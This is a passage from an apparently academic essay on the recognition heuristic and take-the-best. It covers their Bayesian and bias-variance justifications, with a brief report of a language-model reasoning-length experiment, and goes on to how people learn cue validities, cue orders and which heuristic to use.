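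Rich and colleagues object that appealing to evolution only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution. They treat evolution as a search for a set of procedures that produces good enough actions across many situations, and prove that this search is intractable for both resource-rational minds and the adaptive toolbox. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) also addresses this problem. A mind that maximises expected value by brute force would be easier to evolve, because a short program can try every act and pick the best, but the program would take far too long to run.

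The proof rules out a search that works quickly for every possible environment. Evolution took place in only one world, and Rich and colleagues suspect that this world is in some way "friendly" to minds like ours. The recognition heuristic is also a very short rule, so finding it may not have required much searching. But the objection does show that "evolution solved it" is a historical claim that needs its own evidence. Lieder and Griffiths concede part of this and offer a weaker definition, on which a heuristic only has to be the best one given the limited information that people have acquired about their environment. They also write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

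### What the recognition heuristic approximates

Suppose a person must say which of two cities, drawn at random from the large American cities, is larger. She has heard of San Diego but not San Antonio, and she knows nothing else that bears on their sizes. Among the pairs in which she recognises only one city, the recognised city is larger in a proportion α. If her beliefs match these frequencies, she should think that San Diego is larger with probability α. As long as α is above .5, a Bayesian who wants to be right chooses San Diego.

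The recognition heuristic always gives this answer, which is the Bayesian one, so here the heuristic is not an approximation, and unlimited computing power could not improve on it. The person needs to know only that α is above .5, not its precise value.

The two can differ only when she has other evidence, which the heuristic tells her to ignore. In the football experiment, the lesson by itself gave the unknown city only a slight advantage over a recognised city without a team. Five teams remained among the 22 cities that the students had not learned about, so an unknown city had a 5 in 22 chance of having one, and in that case a 78% chance of being larger. If it had no team either, football could not help. The probability that the unknown city was larger was therefore

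$$\frac{5}{22} \times .78 + \frac{17}{22} \times .5 \approx .56.$$

The following calculation is only an illustration of how a Bayesian would combine this with recognition, taking α as .8. It assumes that recognition and the football evidence are independent once it is settled which city is larger. One can then multiply the odds that each gives in favour of the recognised city:

$$\frac{.80}{.20} \times \frac{.44}{.56} \approx 3.1.$$

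Odds of 3.1 to 1 are a probability of about 76%. A Bayesian would therefore choose the recognised city, as the students usually did.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because a football team helps make a city known. A city that a student has never heard of would then have less than a 5 in 22 chance of having a team. That lower chance would weaken the evidence for the unknown city and move the 76% back towards 80%.

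The researchers had also chosen the critical pairs so that the unknown city was larger in half of them, which made recognition useless in those pairs. The students could not have known this, because the researchers had told them only that the pairs came from the 30 largest cities. A Bayesian should choose based on what she has reason to believe, so the recognised city was still the rational choice for them.

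The table extends the calculation to show how strong the contrary evidence would have to be before a Bayesian chose the unrecognised city, assuming that α is .8 and all the evidence is independent.

| Evidence against the recognised city | Chance that the unknown city is larger, from this evidence alone | Chance that the recognised city is larger, with recognition included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
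| It has no team, and the other city may have one | 56% | 76% |
| Three facts, each as strong as the one above | 68% | 65% |
| It has no team, and the other city certainly has one | 78% | 53% |
| Two facts, each as strong as the one above | 93% | 24% |

The Bayesian switches to the unknown city only when the other evidence, taken alone, favours it with a probability higher than α. Even knowing for certain that the unknown city had a team would not quite have been enough. A noncompensatory rule and a fully compensatory calculation can therefore agree in many cases, because recognition is a strong cue and most other cues are weak.

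In experiments by Pachur and his colleagues, nearly half the participants always chose the recognised city, even when three facts counted against it. If each fact was as weak as the football evidence, and α was similar, those participants chose as a Bayesian would. If the facts were much stronger, the participants lost accuracy by ignoring them, and only then does it make sense to call their strategy an approximation.

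Even where the heuristic picks the same city as Bayes's rule, it doesn't indicate how confident to be. Suppose a person is offered a bet that pays one euro if the recognised city is larger and costs three euros if it is not. The bet is worth taking only if the probability that the city is larger is above 75%. At 76% she can expect to gain 4 cents, but at 53% she can expect to lose 88 cents. If she ignores the contrary evidence and assumes 80% every time, she will accept the bet in both cases. The agreement in the table therefore holds for quizzes, where every error counts the same, but not for every decision she might base on her answer.

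In a sense, the heuristic also approximates a different ideal. Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu (2010), in *Why recognition is rational*, treat it as an extreme way of weighting cues that puts all the weight on recognition. Someone who doesn't know the best weights might choose weights that minimize the largest expected error, which statisticians call a minimax strategy. Davis-Stober and colleagues identify conditions under which giving a single cue too much weight is such a strategy.

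Goldstein and Gigerenzer welcomed this result in 2011, although they had earlier objected to theories that start from an optimal method. These positions are compatible because the two researchers use the optimal method to find out when the heuristic works, without assuming that anyone carries it out. A person usually can't check whether the conditions hold, since she doesn't know how the cues correlate with each other and with population. In their words, she is "effectively betting" that the environment has the right structure.

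## Why a reasoner with unlimited computing power might still ignore information

If heuristics were only a way to save effort on fuller calculation, people who use them should lose a little accuracy. Gigerenzer's group expected this when it first compared the predictions of take-the-best and multiple regression. When the researchers asked audiences at their talks to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points worse. It turned out to be more accurate. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute this to a shortage of data, which no amount of computing power can make up for. The less-is-more effect of recognition depends on how many names a person knows, but a person using take-the-best can predict more accurately than one using regression even when both have exactly the same facts.

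### Errors that come from small samples

Suppose a top-league football team adds 60,000 to a city's expected population, and a university adds 40,000. Someone who has seen figures for only a few cities tries to estimate both effects. If she estimates each one separately, her estimates will be right on average, but chance variation in her sample will typically put each one off by about 30,000.

She could instead assume that both features matter equally, average her two estimates and use the result for both. This assumption is false, so her average will centre on 50,000, which is 10,000 too low for football teams and 10,000 too high for universities. But the average depends less on luck than either estimate alone.

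Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average estimate over all possible samples of a given size. Variance measures how much the estimates change from one sample to the next. Noise is what remains unpredictable even to someone who knows the true effects.

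The table applies this to predicting the population of a city with exactly one of the two features. Its figures are in squared units of 10,000 people. They hold if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the person already knows the typical size of a city with neither feature, and the noise is 4.

| Method and sample | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, few cities | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
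| One shared estimate, few cities | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Separate estimates, ten times as many cities | 0 | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 |
| One shared estimate, ten times as many cities | 1 | 0.45 | 4 | 5.45 |

With few cities, the false assumption leads to better predictions. With ten times as many, separate estimates are better.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same point with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree four) was best at predicting the other days. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree three. There, a curve of degree two predicted better than one of degree ten, even though only the degree-ten curve could match the true shape.

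### Take-the-best against regression

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared strategies in 20 environments, ten of which came from a textbook on regression. The tasks included judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two houses had sold for more. The researchers fitted each strategy to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

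| Strategy | Cues looked up | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the original data best but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost only four, as expected if regression had more variance. The bottom row shows that ignoring most of the cues does not help in itself, since checking them in random order does worse than regression. Take-the-best also needs a good cue order, which must be learned from the same scarce data.

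The comparison was not entirely fair to regression. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* explains that the original researchers had reduced numerical cues, such as a house's living space, to above or below the median, which removed detail that regression might have used. Parpart, Jones and Love also reanalysed the house prices in that paper. Take-the-best did better when both methods learned from 20 pairs of houses, but regression did better with 100. This reversal is what the bias-variance account predicts, although the test was easier than predicting the prices of unfamiliar houses because the same 22 houses appeared in the training and test pairs.

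Ordinary regression is also a weak benchmark when data are scarce, so in 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues used the German cities to compare take-the-best with stronger methods, including a neural network and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best did as well or better when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, and worse when it contained more. Brighton pointed out in 2006 that they had tested each method on all the cities, including those in the training sample, which favors methods that fit the training sample closely. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best predicted better than all the other methods at every sample size. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, he found the same pattern in most of the 20 environments.

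A variant of take-the-best helps explain why. When a person reaches the football cue, only the pairs that the exposition cue couldn't decide remain. For these pairs, football may be more or less reliable than its overall validity of .87. The variant recalculates the validity of each cue for the remaining pairs and chooses the next cue accordingly. This fits known data better, but when Brighton tried it on new cities, accuracy fell to about the level of the machine-learning methods. The recalculated validities come from fewer pairs, so they depend more on chance. Ordinary take-the-best avoids this source of error by ignoring how the cues are related.

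Investors face a similar problem. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. A later study compared equal division with 14 optimising models, including his, on seven investment problems. The models had ten years of stock data to estimate their parameters from, and none consistently earned better returns than equal division.

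### When later cues cannot change the answer

Sometimes a person can safely ignore the remaining cues even though she knows exactly what they are worth. Martignon and Hoffrage proved when this is so for a weighted additive strategy. Put the cues in order of validity and call their weights $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_m$. If the weights are in the same order, and each is larger than all the later ones together,

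$$w_i > \sum_{k>i} w_k,$$

then take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy always choose the same object. The halving weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 satisfy this. Even if the exposition cue favoured Essen and all three other cues favoured Bremen, Essen would win by 1 to 7/8. The actual validities of the four cues, .91, .87, .77 and .56, do not satisfy the condition if one uses them as weights, because the last three add up to 2.20.

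This proves only that the two strategies agree, and both would be wrong if the weights were wrong. Katsikopoulos and Martignon found a related condition under which take-the-best gives the best possible answers. If the cues are independent once it is settled which city is larger, Bayes's rule amounts to adding up weights of

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v},$$

where $v$ is a cue's validity. Take-the-best is optimal if each of these weights is larger than the sum of the later ones. Validities of .95, .80, .65 and .55 give weights of 2.94, 1.39, 0.62 and 0.20, which meet the condition. The four cues for Essen and Bremen give 2.31, 1.90, 1.21 and 0.24, which do not. Someone who treated those four cues as independent should have bet on Bremen, by 3.11 to 2.55, even though Essen is larger.

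Validities therefore have to fall off steeply before one good reason can make all the others irrelevant. Even then, take-the-best may not predict best from a small sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues whose importance fell off this steeply, so take-the-best had no bias. The thorough version, which recalculates validities, still predicted better because it had less variance. In a second artificial environment, take-the-best predicted better, again because of variance. So we can't tell from the weights alone which strategy will do best for someone who has to learn from experience.

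### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics can beat regression, but they deny that this shows any benefit in ignoring information. They think heuristics do well because they amount to strong assumptions that happen to suit many environments. In Bayesian terms, these assumptions are a prior, which is what a person believes about the weights before she sees any data. The data largely determine her conclusions when her prior is weak but hardly matter when it is strong.

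Suppose she knows which way each cue points, so no weight can be negative, and believes that every weight is probably close to zero. Her prior for each weight is then the right-hand half of a bell curve with width $\eta$. If $\eta$ is very large, she is in effect doing ordinary regression, except that she can't get the direction of a cue wrong. As $\eta$ gets smaller, the weights shrink towards zero and become more alike. In the limit, each averages about 0.8$\eta$, whatever the data. She can still choose between two cities with such small weights, because only their relative sizes matter. Since the weights are all equal, she is counting cues, which is tallying.

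Take-the-best requires a second model, in which each cue produces its own prediction. With no prior, each prediction uses all the cues and is identical to the one from regression. A stronger prior makes each prediction depend less on the other cues. In the limit, each prediction depends only on its own cue, with a weight of $2v-1$, which is .74 for football and .82 for expositions. A person who then follows the single strongest prediction is using take-the-best, while one who counts the predictions in favour of each city is tallying.

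The prior therefore explains why a person using take-the-best would ignore the relations between cues, but not why they would follow only the strongest prediction. Parpart and her colleagues add that rule separately. Someone who instead added up the same predictions would be using a weighted additive strategy.

They tested both models in the 20 environments from the 1999 contest. They trained the first model on 10, 20 and, where there were enough, 115 pairs, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data. In every environment, some prior of intermediate strength predicted better than either extreme, so the best method used all the information but gave some of it less influence than regression would.

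In the example of football teams and universities, the person could move each estimate four fifths of the way towards their average instead of replacing both with it. With few cities, her total error would then be 9.32, slightly below the 9.5 from assuming equal effects. But if she moved each estimate only halfway, her error would be about 9.9, so she would do better to ignore the difference between the estimates. To choose the right compromise, she would need to know roughly how different the true effects are, which is what she is trying to find out.

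The same difficulty limits what we can conclude from the 20 environments. Parpart and her colleagues tried a range of priors and measured how well each predicted the test pairs. Their results show that a better compromise existed in each environment, but not that someone who had seen ten pairs could have found it. They also gave the first model the true direction of every cue, and regression then beat tallying, which had won in the 1999 contest. Much of regression's error on small samples may therefore come from getting the direction of some cues wrong.

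Still, the result counts heavily against the strongest version of the claim for heuristics. Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote that when less is more, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort to use, but in all 20 environments there was something to gain. The result doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a person who doesn't know how strong her prior should be may do better with take-the-best than with regression or a badly chosen compromise. On this view, a heuristic approximates the inference she would make with the right prior. But she may be unable to make that inference because she knows too little about her environment, rather than because she can't do the computation.

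Parpart and her colleagues leave open whether the brain could carry out the intermediate calculations. If it can't, saving computation is part of the reason people ignore information. If it can, people who seem to use take-the-best may be doing something subtler that usually leads to the same choices.

### Putting most of the weight on recognition

A person who can't estimate how much weight to give each cue, and has no good prior for the weights, could use the fixed minimax weights that Davis-Stober and colleagues derive. These minimize the worst-case expected squared distance between her weights and the best possible ones. They depend only on how the cues correlate with one another, so she doesn't need to know how well any cue predicts the criterion.

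Recognition should get extra weight if it correlates with the other cues more strongly than they do with each other. In one example, five other cues are uncorrelated with each other but equally correlated with recognition, and the best fixed weights are .71 for recognition and .32 for each of the others. German cities fit this pattern fairly well. In data from 25 people, recognition correlated .29 on average with the nine standard cues, which correlated only .11 on average with each other. This makes sense if people hear about cities partly because of the cities' football teams, universities and so on, since recognition then partly reflects each of those cues.

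This does not show that recognition should decide alone. The optimal strategy is still compensatory, because with a weight of .71 for recognition and .32 for each other cue, any three of the other cues can together outweigh recognition. The strategy is also compensatory with 100 other cues. Each then gets a weight of only about .07, but their weights sum to about 7, ten times the weight of recognition.

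Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that when the other cues are uncorrelated with each other, relying only on recognition has the same worst-case error as ignoring recognition and weighting all the others equally. In one of their examples, where the other cues are somewhat correlated, recognition alone had a lower worst-case error than regression for samples of up to about 30 cases. With unlimited data, regression would be best. They suggest that a being with unlimited computing power but little data would use something much like the recognition heuristic. This seems right if "much like" means giving recognition a large weight, and if the being wants protection against the worst case. If it had some idea of how valid the cues were, it could do better.

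### Uncertainty about one's own reliability

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) gives a different reason to stop early, which would apply even if data were plentiful and computing power unlimited. It comes from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, agents choose actions that minimise expected free energy, which depends on both the outcomes they prefer and how their beliefs are likely to change.

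Bogdan considers an agent that is unsure how reliable its own prior and evidence are. The agent learns something about the question from each new cue, which counts as a benefit, $I(k)$ for the $k$th cue. The cue also changes the agent's beliefs about its own reliability, which counts as a penalty, $C(k)$. The agent should stop looking at cues once $C(k)$ exceeds $I(k)$. Bogdan proves that an agent that is uncertain enough about its reliability reaches this point before it has used all the cues.

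The proof depends on the agent treating a change in her beliefs about her own reliability as a loss. Someone who only wants to name the larger city has no reason to do so, since learning how far to trust her evidence should, if anything, help her. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if the agent maximised expected utility instead. The theory therefore doesn't show that stopping early makes people more accurate, and it doesn't conflict with Good's theorem about free information.

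The link to take-the-best is also weaker than it first appears. Bogdan proves that the agent makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best if each cue's $\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$ is larger than the sum of the later cues' values, a condition Katsikopoulos and Martignon had already found. When this condition holds, later cues can't change the answer, so the agent would make the same choices if it used every cue. In a simpler version of the model with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of values. Bogdan conjectures that the recognition heuristic follows from the same principle but has not derived it.

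Bogdan tested the idea on seven language models, with reasoning steps standing in for cues. The models answered 45 questions under five instructions, which ranged from answering immediately to reasoning for about 15 steps or with no set length. Some questions had no settled answer, such as forecasts of one-off events and ethical dilemmas, and others were controls with definite answers. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the unsettled questions by about 17 percentage points (95% credible interval 8 to 26), with no such drop on the controls. The effect was clear in the middle-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two most advanced systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

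This is good evidence that telling a language model to reason for longer can make its answers worse on some kinds of question. It is much weaker evidence for the theory, because the model produces its own reasoning steps, whereas a cue such as a football team is a fact about the world. A long chain of reasoning might go wrong because errors build up or the model starts to hedge, even if there is no penalty for learning about its own reliability. "Accuracy" is also hard to interpret for questions that Bogdan chose because they have no objective answer. The benchmark is designed to compare some responses with an answer fixed in advance and to have raters judge others for coherence.

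The experiment cannot show why people ignore cues, since no people took part and the questions did not involve choosing between objects by cues of known validity. But researchers could test the theory on people. If people use heuristics to save effort, as resource rationality suggests, they should use them less when thinking takes less effort, for example when they have plenty of time and can write everything down. Bogdan predicts that people who are very unsure how far to trust their evidence will go on ignoring cues even then. An experimenter could give participants the same facts about pairs of cities, vary how much they know about the reliability of those facts, and see whether the less certain participants stop considering cues sooner when they have unlimited time.

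## How people could learn what recognition and other cues are worth

An experimenter can tell participants how far to trust each fact about a city. In ordinary life people have to find this out for themselves, and it is only part of what they would need to learn before they could use the heuristics that Gigerenzer's group describes. Three separate things need explaining:

- **What a cue is worth.** A person has to know which way a cue points (whether well-known cities tend to be large or small) and roughly how often it is right.
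- **Strategy selection.** Someone who can use both take-the-best and tallying has to choose between them.
- **Strategy discovery.** Someone who has never used take-the-best has to arrive at it somehow.

Both strategies depend on some knowledge of cues. Even tallying requires a person to know which way each cue points.

### Inherited or learned

Goldstein and Gigerenzer allow that people might learn from experience whether recognised objects rank high or low, or might inherit this knowledge. Their example of an inherited rule is the Norway rat's preference for food it has smelled on another rat's breath. In an experiment that Galef published in 1987, rats smelled a new food on their neighbours. A week later they ate that food and a second new one, and an injection then made them ill. When they next had the choice, they avoided the food they had not smelled on their neighbours, although as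 far as they could tell either food could have caused the illness.

This shows that rats rely on recognition, but it doesn't show that the tendency is innate, because the rats could have learned earlier in life that what other rats eat is safe. Gigerenzer and Gray (2017) write that humans and animals "have discovered through experience" that recognition is useful, and they include food choice among its uses.

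An inherited rule would not be enough for people, because whether they should choose the option they recognize depends on the question. If someone is asked which of two villages is farther from her home, she should probably pick the one she has never heard of. People might inherit a general tendency to treat familiar things as larger or safer, but they would still have to learn where it applies. Wellner, Wareham and van Rooij also doubt that evolution alone can explain how people come to have heuristics that suit their environments.

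### Checking a cue when the answer is unknown

Learning what recognition is worth looks impossible at first, because a person who doesn't know the cities' populations can't calculate her own α.

She may need only a few examples with known answers. Suppose someone tells her the answers for five randomly chosen pairs in which she had heard of only one city. If α is .8, there is a 94% chance that the recognised city is larger in most of the five. If α is .6, the chance is 68%. She can find the direction of a strong cue from a few examples, and a cue whose direction is hard to find isn't worth much anyway. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann tested simple heuristics on 63 data sets on varied subjects and likewise found that they can improve substantially after only a few examples.

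To learn from examples how well recognition predicts a city's population, a person needs some examples of cities she hadn't heard of, and these are hard to get. Most people rarely see population figures for obscure places. When she does see such a figure, she also learns the city's name, so she has to notice at that moment that it was new to her. It would be easier to notice that, among the cities she knows, those she hears about most are large, and to assume that the pattern extends to cities she has never heard of.

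She could also pick up the idea from other people. In Conan Doyle's story *The Final Problem*, Sherlock Holmes marvels that Professor Moriarty "pervades London, and no one has heard of him". Pachur, Todd and colleagues point out that this remark assumes extraordinary people usually become known. Readers understand it without explanation, so the assumption is evidently common. But she can learn only the general idea this way, because nobody teaches children that a Swiss city's fame is a guide to its population but not to its distance from Interlaken.

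People may presume, without checking, that what they have often heard of is important or large until something makes them doubt it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein suppose that people treat the recognition heuristic as a default in roughly this way. Research on belief gives this idea some support. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and her colleagues showed people true and false statements over three weeks, and the more often a statement appeared, the more confident people became that it was true. In later experiments by Daniel Gilbert, people under time pressure tended to believe even statements that he had told them were false. Time pressure also makes people follow recognition more when they judge how common diseases are, although recognition is a poor guide there. Following recognition may therefore be a quick first response that takes time to overrule.

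People estimate that countries they don't know have small populations, but they place unfamiliar diseases in the middle of the range of frequencies rather than at the bottom. A single default assumption that unfamiliar things are small or rare cannot explain this difference. We would also need to explain where the default comes from. The assumption could be inherited, or it could be a habit formed over years in which familiar things usually turned out to be larger.

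### Do people adjust to how valid recognition is?

Pohl's participants chose the recognised Swiss city in 89% of cases when asked about population and in 54% when asked about distance from Interlaken. *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory* lists similar comparisons and adds a new one. The right-hand column below gives estimates of how often people relied on recognition, which are lower than accordance rates.

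| Question | Recognition validity | Reliance on recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cities: population | .86 | .66 |
| Swiss cities: distance from Interlaken | .51 | .08 |
| Italian cities: population | .87 | .65 |
| Italian cities: height above sea level | .53 | .20 |
| American cities: population | .90 | .80 |
| Infectious diseases: frequency | .62 | .30 |
| Cities worldwide: population | .77 | .79 |
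| Cities worldwide: closeness to Dubai | .45 | .22 |

Gigerenzer and Goldstein found the same tendency across 43 experiments or experimental conditions, where accordance rates correlated .57 with recognition validity. The exact figure means little because the experiments differ widely and some fall outside the conditions Gigerenzer and Goldstein set for the heuristic, but the positive correlation agrees with the direct comparisons.

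Among people answering the same questions, those with a higher α generally do not follow recognition more often. So a correlation like this probably did not arise because each person followed recognition about as often as it was right for her, say 80% of the time when her α was .8. When Pachur and two colleagues asked people how valid their own recognition was for British cities, the average estimate was .71, exactly the true average, but the correlation between individuals' estimates and their actual validities was −.03. People seem to have a good idea of how useful recognition is for a subject, but not of how useful their own recognition is. The lack of correlation between individuals may be partly statistical, because a correlation is hard to detect when α varies little. In a study of diseases, for example, most participants had an α between .55 and .65.

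The comparison with Dubai tested whether the same people adjust their reliance on recognition to the question. Ninety-nine Americans judged 70 pairs drawn from 15 cities, some famous (Seoul, Cape Town) and some obscure (Erdenet, Fuyang). They judged each pair twice, once for which city had more inhabitants and once for which was closer to Dubai. Eighty-seven of them relied more on recognition for population than for distance. When they chose a recognised city over an unrecognised one, their average confidence was 53 out of 100 for population and 44 for distance. But people for whom recognition was a more accurate guide were neither more confident nor more reliant on it. Half of the participants left the browser window at some point and could have looked things up, but excluding them made little difference to the main results.

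People who relied heavily on recognition in one task also tended to do so in the other (correlation .38). This suggests that people differ in how much they like to rely on recognition, and that they adjust their reliance from different starting points.

People apparently come to a test with a belief about how well recognition works for the subject as a whole. Recognition is a good guide to the height of mountains in general, but Pohl once selected a set of mountains for which it was hardly better than chance. His participants still usually chose the mountain they recognised. In 2017 he and his colleagues confirmed that people's reliance on recognition depends on how valid it is for the whole subject, not for the particular objects in the test.

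People could form such a belief without knowing any populations, by thinking about how they come to hear of cities. Newspapers have reason to write more about large cities, but no reason to write more about cities near Dubai. I think this is the most plausible answer to the puzzle of the unknown criterion, though these studies didn't test it directly. But people may instead use whatever else they know when it seems better than recognition. In the Dubai experiment, participants' other knowledge was about equally valid for both questions, .64 for population and .67 for distance. It was less valid than recognition for population and more valid for distance, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

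### Older people and children

If people have to learn when to trust recognition, their age might matter. Pachur, Mata and Schooler (2009) compared young and old adults in *Cognitive Aging and the Adaptive Use of Recognition in Decision Making*. Older people have worse recognition memory, but what they recognised was as useful a guide as it was for young adults. Both groups relied on recognition more where it was more valid, but the older adults had more trouble ignoring it for particular items. Measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, helped explain this difference.

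Adjusting how much to rely on recognition for a whole subject and for a single name therefore seem to be different skills, and the second requires thinking about each name separately. Pachur, Todd and colleagues suggest a shortcut. If a person can easily recall the one place where she heard a city's name, such as a friend's account of a holiday, recognizing the name is weak evidence that the city is large. If no particular occasion comes to mind, she has probably met the name in many places, which is stronger evidence. This is only a conjecture, but it would let her judge what recognition is worth without knowing any populations. It would also take effort after she recognizes the name, and that effort may become harder with age.

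In 2016 Sebastian Horn, Azzurra Ruggeri and Pachur tested children and adolescents on questions where recognition was either a good or a poor guide. Nine-year-olds already relied on recognition systematically, but only the oldest group, aged about 17, adjusted their reliance to how good a guide it was. This is consistent with people relying on recognition by default from early on and learning its limits later. It does not show that the default is innate, because nine-year-olds have had years to notice that important things come up often.

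### The cue order that take-the-best needs

To use the recognition heuristic, a person needs to know only the direction of one cue, whereas take-the-best requires knowing the direction of every cue and their order. In 2002 the psychologists Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson objected that working out this order takes a great deal of information and computation. Most of the work involved in a strategy that looks simple in use may therefore come before it is used.

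Todd and Dieckmann, in *Heuristics for Ordering Cue Search in Decision Making*, give a formula for that cost. To calculate the validities of $C$ cues from $N$ objects, a person has to check every cue on every pair, which takes

$$C \times \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

checks. For nine cues and 83 German cities, this is 30,627. Take-the-best then looks up 4.23 cues per decision on average. Tallying looks up all nine but needs no order, so take-the-best saves fewer than five look-ups each time. It would take about 6,400 decisions to recover the cost, and there are only 3,403 pairs. Moreover, a person who could do this calculation would already know the population of every city and would have no use for cues.

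Juslin and Persson proposed instead that people remember individual examples and judge a new city by its resemblance to those they know. People then don't have to calculate cue validities in advance, but they have more to work out when they make a decision.

Their objection undermines the claim that take-the-best needs little computation, unless people have an easier way to find a good cue order. The accuracy of take-the-best in the tests on new data is unaffected, because the researchers estimated the cue order from only part of the data in those tests.

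Even the full calculation doesn't always give the best order. In this invented example, a person already knows the answers for five pairs of cities:

| Pair | Football team | Airport | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | right | no difference |
| 3 | right | right | no difference |
| 4 | no difference | wrong | right |
| 5 | no difference | no difference | right |

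The validities are 1 for football, 3/4 for airports and 2/3 for universities. She gets pair 4 wrong if she checks the cues in that order, but gets all five pairs right if she checks universities before airports.

Nine cues can be ordered in 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways. A computer can try them all, but 15 cues can be ordered in more than a trillion ways. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that unless P = NP, no fast method can always find the order that makes the fewest errors, or even guarantee an order that makes at most twice as many errors as the best one, or any other fixed multiple.

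They also proved that a fast method finds an error-free order whenever one exists. It recalculates the validities for the remaining pairs after choosing each cue. In the example, this puts universities second. Take-the-best's own order can produce errors even when an error-free order exists.

These proofs concern pairs whose answers the person already knows. In Brighton's tests, recalculating validities fit known pairs better but predicted new cities worse, so the best order for past cases may not be the one a learner should use. A learner also doesn't need the best order to do well. When Todd and Dieckmann tried all 362,880 orders on the German cities with complete information about the cues, accuracy ranged from 62% to 75.8% and averaged 70%. The validity order scored 74.2%, and 7,421 other orders did better.

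### Learning an order from experience

Todd and Dieckmann then simulated people who start with a random order of cues. Each simulated person decides between two cities by the first cue that distinguishes them, finds out whether she was right, and adjusts the order. The table gives the accuracy, on all the pairs, of the order she has reached after 100 decisions.

| Rule | What she does after each answer | Accuracy |
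|---|---|---|
| Validity | recalculates how often each cue has been right and re-sorts them all | 72.4% |
| Tally | counts each cue's right answers minus its wrong ones and re-sorts them all | 72.1% |
| Tally swap | keeps the same count, but only lets neighbouring cues change places | 71.9% |
| Simple swap | moves the cue she used up one place if it was right and down one if it was wrong | 71.4% |
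| Move to front | puts the cue she used first, whether or not it was right | 69.9% |

Most of these rules beat a random order, and the simple ones do almost as well as the validity rule. But after 100 decisions even the validity rule has closed only a little more than half the gap between a random order and the true validity order.

Progress is slow because she stops at the first cue that distinguishes the two cities and learns nothing about the remaining cues. A highly valid cue that rarely distinguishes cities, such as being the national capital, may stay near the bottom of her list because she usually decides on another cue before reaching it. In data on the life expectancy of mammals, where the more valid cues also tended to distinguish more pairs, the validity rule reached 77.3% after 100 decisions, close to the 78.2% of the true order.

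Small differences between cues take especially long to learn. To be reasonably sure that the exposition cue (.91) is better than the football cue (.87), a person would need to see whether each cue was right on about 500 independent pairs. Mixing up two cues that are almost equally good usually lowers accuracy only slightly.

The simulation partly answers Juslin and Persson's objection, because the person learns from decisions she has to make anyway and needs no separate preparation. But it assumes that she finds out the right answer after every decision. That is realistic for choosing a supermarket checkout line, one of Todd and Dieckmann's examples, because she soon sees which line moves faster, but it is much less realistic for city populations.

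People can learn good cue orders faster with help from others. In *How to Learn Good Cue Orders*, Garcia-Retamero, Takezawa and Gigerenzer simulated groups of ten in which each member learned from five pairs of her own. All ten then adopted the order of whoever had answered best on those pairs, and they repeated this until each had seen 100 pairs. With the validity rule, these groups became more accurate than people who knew the true validities. More than half of the orders they reached beat the true validity order, which only 2% of all possible orders do. Even a single exchange, after each member had seen 50 pairs, was enough to match the true validity order.

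Some of this advantage comes from having more data, since the group sees 1,000 pairs in all. The members also need to know who did best, which again requires somebody to know the right answers. So the simulation shows only that culture could supply good cue orders.

What do real people learn? Todd and Dieckmann report that in their own experiments the tally swap rule best described how participants ordered cues. Rakow, Hinvest and colleagues (2004), in *Simple heuristics from the adaptive toolbox*, had people make choices in environments based on real data and then rate the cues. The ratings showed some learning of validity, and of how often each cue distinguished the options, when the cues differed widely in these respects. But participants partly confused the two. Their ratings leaned towards a third quantity, success, which is how often a person would be right if she used the cue whenever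 it distinguished the options and guessed otherwise. If a cue has validity $v$ and distinguishes a share $d$ of the pairs, its success is

$$s = dv + \frac{1-d}{2}.$$

The national capital cue is never wrong, but it distinguishes so few pairs that its success is only .51. If the football cue distinguishes 30% of pairs, its success is .61. Someone who ranks cues by success would therefore check for a football team before checking whether either city is the capital, the reverse of their order in take-the-best. Moving the capital cue down the list can change the answer in at most 82 pairs, or 2.4% of the total.

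## How people learn which heuristic to use

On the four cues in the first example, take-the-best picks Essen and the weighted additive strategy picks Bremen. A person who has learned the validity of every cue can therefore get different answers depending on the strategy she uses. Psychologists once supposed that people weigh up the likely accuracy and effort of each strategy before choosing one, but that calculation also takes effort. Later theories require less calculation because they rely on what a person can remember and how well each strategy has worked for her before.

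### What memory leaves to choose from

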